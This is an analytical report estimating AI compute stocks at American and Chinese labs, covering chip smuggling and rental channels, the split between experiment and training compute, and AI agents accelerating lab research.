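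Epoch AI warns that it can be clear which of two companies has more compute even when their intervals overlap, because the estimates can share the same error. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than analysts think, for example, the estimates for all its big customers are too high. Outside information can also show which company has more. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because it had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

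### The five largest American developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, the latest date with estimates for all five labs.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
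| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and site research |

Epoch AI now estimates SpaceXAI's compute at 635,000 because it assigns a one-in-three chance that part of an extension to Colossus 2 was already running.

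The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers therefore had 38% of the running total with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one. The 51% figure is too high, because a longer delay would also mean fewer running chips at DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run openly available models or serve smaller developers.

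These numbers are a year old, and fleets have been growing three- or fourfold a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. By mid-2026, SpaceX's own lab had about 1.1 million H100e, even after SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, a prospectus for a stock market listing, with audited accounts for 2025. The accounts give expenses in dollars, so outsiders can use them to check the spending figures behind Epoch AI's estimates and, if they assume a price, the chip counts.

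Epoch AI used a reported figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expense was 160% of its revenue that year. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the filing, gives the revenue as $4.6 billion. Together they imply an expense of about $7.4 billion, which is 8% above the number Epoch AI used and within the range it allowed.

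The timing was further off. Epoch AI was right that growth came late in 2025, but it came even later than the central estimate assumed. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) put Anthropic's spending at $2.33 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves about $5 billion for the second half. Parekh's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $940 million in the first quarter and so about $1.39 billion in the second quarter. Extending that growth back to the start of the year gives a spending rate of about $3.1 billion a year instead of $3.58 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that means Anthropic had about 180,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which is below the central estimate of 209,000 but well inside the interval.

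Anthropic's accounts also give an estimate of its compute at the end of 2025 that doesn't rely on OpenAI's memo. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a compute cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half, so the first quarter cost about $3.3 billion. Together with spending in the second half of 2025, this suggests that Anthropic was spending around $12 billion a year at the end of 2025. At August 2025 market prices for long contracts, about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would pay for between 860,000 and 1.05 million H100e. To have the 1.19 million that Epoch AI estimates in the table, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.15 per H100e-hour. That price is plausible because so many of the chips it uses are Amazon's and Google's, so the filing suggests a somewhat lower number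 but doesn't rule out Epoch AI's.

Dividing a lab's spending by a normal price no longer gives a reliable estimate of its compute for 2026. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month from October. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the 2025 price under a long contract. Anthropic's amended filing puts its more expensive short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). That sum would rent about 1.6 million H100e for the quarter at 2025's long-contract prices, but only about 500,000 at the price Google agreed to pay.

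Anthropic's future commitments are even less useful for counting chips, though they made the biggest headlines. Forlini's total for them, $542 billion to $567 billion, covers contracts of up to twenty years, some starting as late as 2031.

### The training compute of an undisclosed model

A lab's compute stock gives outsiders only a loose upper limit on the training compute of any one model, since the lab divides its chips among many uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes or token counts of their best models, so outsiders can't apply the rule of six.

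Sometimes the developer reveals which cluster it has built, and outsiders guess the length of the run and the MFU. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta built a cluster of that size in late 2024, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Under the same assumptions, those chips would perform about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so assuming Meta had used the whole cluster would overestimate the run's compute threefold.

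If the hardware is secret as well, analysts can estimate compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They look at how scores rise with compute among models whose compute they know, then find the amount that matches the new model's scores. If a lab three times as efficient as its peers trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this method would overestimate the compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method is also less reliable for reasoning models. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with a reported 5% more chip-hours, and an analyst who saw only R1's scores could easily have inferred a much larger run.

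For OpenAI and Anthropic, the compute stock is better evidence than the training compute of their models. OpenAI's stock is known to within about 30% either way, if its power disclosures are accurate, while Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025. Both kinds of evidence are weak for DeepMind, because Google discloses neither DeepMind's share of its chips nor the size of its models. For DeepSeek, training compute is the better evidence. The uncertainty about V3's training compute comes mainly from doubts about the reported token count, while the highest estimate of DeepSeek's chips is more than twenty times the number it acknowledged using.

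## How much compute do Chinese labs have?

Chinese companies import AI chips legally, buy them from Chinese makers such as Huawei, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips located in other countries. The most complete public attempt to add up all four sources is from ChinaTalk, which put the total at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. The five largest American developers together had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025. The Chinese total covers every company and agency in the country, so the labs have only part of it.

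| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second writer at ChinaTalk instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the second writer described the work as largely guessing and thought both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to match.

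### Which chips the published totals count

China's share of the world's AI compute is about 6% or about 10% in Epoch AI's data, depending mostly on whether smuggled chips are counted. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 China had 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, about 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises the share to 9 or 10%. The dataset described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) left out smuggled chips until 30 April 2026, so a share taken from it before that date is too low.

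Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on a newer dataset that uses customs records to track where chips end up, estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% is in the United States. Neither dataset counts a chip as Chinese because a Chinese lab rents it. If a Chinese lab rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip is counted under Malaysia in the customs data and under its owner in the ownership data. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, which includes rentals, is about 14% of the world total.

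Other percentages use a different denominator. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, which is an even smaller percentage of the world total.

Counting chips instead of H100 equivalents (H100e) makes China look much closer to the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, a ratio of about one to three. China's 1.5 million H20s are a third of its chip count but equal only about 224,000 H100e.

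IFP's estimate of China's compute at the end of 2026 is coincidentally also 4.6 million, but in H100e. The Russian article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that IFP counted all four channels. The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) gives IFP's shares as about 24% rented and 22% smuggled. That is roughly a million H100e from each, which leaves about 2.5 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

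In a speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate, a Chinese official put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if the official meant 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for its three channels inside China.

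### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest channel to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's count of these imports is the number of A100s, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the October 2022 controls. China probably bought about 198,000 of them, equivalent to 62,000 H100e. Sales of the chips Nvidia later designed for China are easier to trace. Chinese buyers got about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the rules tightened in October 2023, then about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. The H800s add up to half as many H100e as the H20s, although there were thirteen times as many H20s.

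The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell the much more powerful H200. King reports a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, which would give one buyer a third as much compute as all the H20s China ever bought. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, September 2026) described Chinese buyers as avoiding American chips even where licences existed.

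### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Alibaba's chip unit came second with about 70,000, and Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms made the rest. These figures measure theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap with Nvidia in practice.

Many of the chips also contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled both, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026.

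Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. Huawei therefore designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, around slower memory that CXMT could supply in quantity. The 950PR suits the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. A second version, the 950DT, has faster memory and can handle both stages.

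Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by asking how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each has roughly seven times the computing power of one of Huawei's. Only 16% of Huawei's chips use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as China will make in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11%.

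IFP's estimate for 2026 is lower still. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites IFP's range, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, so even the top of the range is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. Both estimates put Huawei very far behind Nvidia, but they differ by hundreds of thousands of H100e on how much China can add to its own stock in a year.

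Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100e in August 2026. The first building, with 19,000, was running by June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. A fourth building should bring the total to about 104,000 around the end of this year. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, call the site one of the largest data centres in China by AI computing capacity, but it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

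Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 890 for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. China's plentiful electricity can make up for that inefficiency, but only if there are enough chips. Horinger holds less than 5% of the compute that is inside China according to ChinaTalk's figures. If one of the country's largest sites has such a small share, most of the chips must be spread over many places, and no lab can easily use them for a single training run.

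### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's headline estimate of chip smuggling depends heavily on one assumption. One part of the estimate tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other examines the market for them in China.

The first half starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total got there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia's inspectors could find only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing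 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, though nobody has shown where they went.

Epoch AI then discounts the list for false or exaggerated reports, treating about 80% as accurate, and separately for chips in each case that never reached China. It scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the total, based on research into tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

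A rough calculation gives a figure not far from the 530,000 H100e that Epoch AI's model produces for this half. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all of the roughly 30,000 H100e in the smaller cases, the total is about 190,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the discount for inaccurate reports. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000.

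Lowering only the detection rate, the share of smuggling that gets caught, from 80% to 10% raises the estimate from about 190,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for this half is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The evidence for that rate comes from other crimes. Epoch AI gives the range for the rate as 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a note, but the lower limit, which determines how high the total can go, is the same in both.

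The second half multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. Each dealer could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months when Nvidia couldn't sell the H20. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these dealers and scaled the result up to cover the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

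Epoch AI combined the two halves by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the first, and got a median of 660,000 H100e with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to that of the second half, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging pulls the middle upwards. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two halves are independent. The halves share some cases, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in mid-2025 may include Supermicro servers from the indictment. The published interval therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

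Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS, another Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the sellers' numbers unreliable. ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025 to CNAS's 140,000 to get the 452,000 in its national total. The same ChinaTalk model had given 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30%.

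| Year | CNAS or ChinaTalk, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks more of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s, and about half of the 2025 chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, while Epoch AI converts the same estimate to the 103,000 H100e in the table. The rough agreement among the three estimates adds little confidence, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

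### The customs records

Trade data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's summary of its research. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap for Malaysia alone would buy around 180,000 H100e, about a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of this may be the same hardware as in the Megaspeed case, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia.

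Part of such a gap can have a legitimate cause. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that China records the country where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. A server made in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Although the customs category also includes ordinary servers, Nanos and colleagues argue that AI hardware makes up much of the trade, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, much of it direct imports into China.

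*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the security research group C4ADS, also used trade data, along with Chinese government records and company registers. It identifies likely smuggling routes, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. These findings make it hard to doubt that chips are being smuggled, but the amount is still uncertain.

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The conversion used for OpenAI's power figures turns 1.5 gigawatts into 1.0 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included power for cooling.

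SemiAnalysis's figure appears to be two or three times Epoch AI's 660,000, but Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025. If smugglers repeated their 2025 volume in 2026, Epoch AI's total would now be about 1.1 million, and the trade data suggest that they smuggled more than that. IFP's estimate of roughly 1 million for the end of 2026 is also consistent with this, so none of the three estimates need be badly wrong. If SemiAnalysis's figure were for the end of 2025 instead, it would be in the upper part of Epoch AI's interval or just above it.

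### Rented chips

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. King could only narrow the amount China rents to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

The two limits are far apart because they measure different things. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use left about 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million, which is the most that Chinese customers could rent if no other customers rented any. For the lower limit, King added up the deals that journalists had found. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if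 the reports are accurate, but the list would miss any unreported deals.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million also starts from known clusters. The largest is one that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and its size is the least certain. ChinaTalk then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, so its estimate has the same weakness as the smuggling models. Individual deals can be large. According to Carnegie Endowment research (2026), a $1.2 billion agreement gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or about 38,000 H100e, through a Japanese provider.

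Chinese labs can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. But the chips in a training run mainly need to communicate quickly with each other, which they can do within one building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. People in the data-centre business told Caijing (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*) that many Chinese AI companies now train abroad and serve users from chips at home. Many of the rented chips are Blackwells that China can't legally buy, so they may matter more for the quality of Chinese models than their share of the total suggests.

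IFP expected this channel to grow from 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It assumed the rules would not change, but since November the United States has required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and other labs

Estimates for individual Chinese labs are much less reliable than those for the country as a whole. Even if the labs had half of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for China, a generous assumption because China has many other users, their combined compute would have been less than OpenAI's alone at the end of 2025.

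DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. Each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they would provide about 81,000 H100e. That would be as much as the entire Horinger site held in August, and more than three times the 24,500 H100e implied by SemiAnalysis's early 2025 count of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips. It would be less than 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

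The chips may also take a while to arrive. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek would need half of them. The planned chips shouldn't count towards DeepSeek's current compute.

A leaked transcript attributed to Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, also discusses the company's computing infrastructure. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the transcript's technical statements as claims to be tested. It also examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Those chips would equal about 17,000 H100e if they were Huawei 910Bs, or about 38,000 if they were 910Cs. Either way, the cluster would be large by Chinese standards but small by American ones.

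The most specific public claim about the compute of Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, comes from the US government. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged on X that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to get around the export controls. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied the next day that China opposed politicizing technology and trade, but in Caijing's account he neither confirmed nor denied that the cluster existed.

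Kratsios gave no chip count to convert to H100e, and renting the chips would generally have been legal at the time. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad. Indirect evidence also suggests that Moonshot depends on foreign compute. According to 정, the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access, a delay that a lab with enough chips at home would have no reason to expect.

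## Why does a lab need far more chips than its final training run uses?

DeepSeek's V3 training run used at most about a sixth of the lab's chip-hours for the year, and such a small share is normal. Labs also use their chips to serve users and run experiments, and each of these usually takes more chip time than training the models they release.

### Where a year's compute goes

The best-documented case is OpenAI, which reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of this went to research and development, which leaves a little under $2 billion for running models for users. The final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5, cost only about $500 million. For every chip used for a final run, nine were used for other research and between three and four for serving users.

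The $500 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate of what it would cost, at cloud prices, to train all the models OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025. Epoch AI counted rehearsals for those training runs as experiments. The estimate could be off by a factor of two, but even if the true figure were $1 billion, final runs would account for only a fifth of the research budget.

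Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese labs whose finances are public, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They do so even though their budgets are small compared with those of richer labs. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Although both labs could study what richer labs had already done, they evidently still had to find out a great deal for themselves. Epoch AI also cites a report that training accounted for $4.1 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, or about 60%, but that figure doesn't separate final runs from experiments.

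A lab's need for compute can grow even when its final training runs shrink. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because the company's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Labs can also move chips from one use to another within days. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week, the number of reinforcement learning chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models, where researchers had plenty of experiments waiting, took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

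### What the experiments are for

Researchers can't work out on paper whether a new idea will improve a large model, so they have to train models to find out. They begin by training a small model twice, once in the usual way and once with a single change, such as a different attention mechanism or mix of data. Changing one thing at a time lets them identify what caused any difference. They then repeat the comparison with other settings, because a good idea can fail under settings that don't suit it.

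If the gain persists, they test it on a larger model, and then on an even larger one. Small tests can mislead because some gains shrink as models grow and others appear only at scale. Finally, the researchers combine the changes that still help, which may interfere with each other, and test the whole recipe at a sizable fraction of full size.

Suppose the imaginary lab that trained a model with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP had started with a thousand ideas. Each of its smallest tests trains a model with 1 billion active parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about ten hours on eight H100s. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the compute adds up.

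| Stage | Candidates | Runs for each | Size of a run (final run = 1) | Total cost in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1,000 ideas | 5 | 1/20,000 | 0.25 |
| Medium models | 100 ideas | 5 | 1/1,000 | 0.50 |
| Large models | 20 ideas | 2 | 1/50 | 0.80 |
| Rehearsals | 5 combined recipes | 1 | 1/5 | 1.00 |

The experiments use about two and a half times as much compute as the final run, and 980 of the 1,000 ideas never reach a large model. Real labs also use research chips to generate training data, do basic research and repeat runs that failed for technical reasons, which helps explain how OpenAI's ratio could reach nine to one.

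A lab with a tenth of this compute budget could try all thousand ideas on small models, as in the first row of the table, but it would have no compute left to learn which gains persist in larger ones. Or it could start with a hundred ideas and take two of them as far as the large models. It could also take ten times as long to run the full programme, but the frontier would have moved by then. If it settled for a final model that took a tenth of the compute, it could shrink all its experiments in proportion and test as many ideas as the lab with the full budget, but only at scales that lab had already moved beyond.

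DeepSeek had enough compute to run its early R1 experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, but academics have to start with much smaller ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago team's tests of well-known algorithmic improvements on a 165-million-parameter model. The team didn't have enough compute to test a full mixture-of-experts design like V3's.

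### AI agents as research staff

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what went wrong. Every step uses inference, so a lab that delegates research to agents is using chips to do work that would otherwise need more staff. For such a lab, H100e understates how useful chips that are good at inference but poor at training, such as the H20, are for research.

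OpenAI now does this on a large scale. By mid-August 2026, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives figures for October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. The median in mid-August was just over $600.

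At $2 an hour each, $2,400 a day would rent 50 H100s around the clock. The median researcher's agents probably occupy fewer chips than that, because list prices normally include a profit margin. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers were already using over $7,000 a day in August. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, compared with the roughly $350,000 a year that Epoch AI gives as typical pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI.

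OpenAI also estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers changed what they delegated over the same months, so part of the rise may come from choosing tasks better. Staff still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

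Finished tasks don't necessarily add up to better models. During eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much the models themselves had improved. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

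Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers can do little to check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. The speed-up still depends on chips, though, because the agents run on them. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A larger experiment budget may have helped too. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*),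 so outsiders can't tell how close its researchers are to running short of compute for experiments.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that agents can replace people, but it isn't evidence that agents or people can replace experiments.

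Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour can replace experiments, but that it takes a lot of labour to do so. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods. If each had contributed half of past growth, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute, or two and a half times as fast if methods had contributed two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up itself, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

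She then assumes that progress in methods depends equally on labour and experiment compute:

rate of progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her guess to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure depends on a formula she chose for its simplicity.

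Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It equals one in Cotra's formula. If it is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below one, the amount of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in the labs' mix of researchers and compute with changes in the relative prices of the two. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counted research compute in the ordinary way, gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which suggested that the two inputs were good substitutes.

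In their second model, they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model the same compute could run. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. The number of these experiments per researcher hardly responded to their price, with an estimated elasticity close to zero.

The difference matters a lot for a lab with few chips. Suppose labour and experiments start out equally important, and a lab then loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute. To keep up its old pace, it would need two and a half times as many researchers with an elasticity of 2.6, or ten times as many with Cotra's formula. With an elasticity near zero, it couldn't keep up that pace however many researchers it hired.

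Data from four labs can't show which model is right, because that depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world's compute is now enough for fewer frontier-size runs. Josephson replies that a test on dozens or hundreds of H100s now counts as small at a leading lab, but it is far beyond what outsiders can afford and may be large enough to reveal gains that tiny models would miss.

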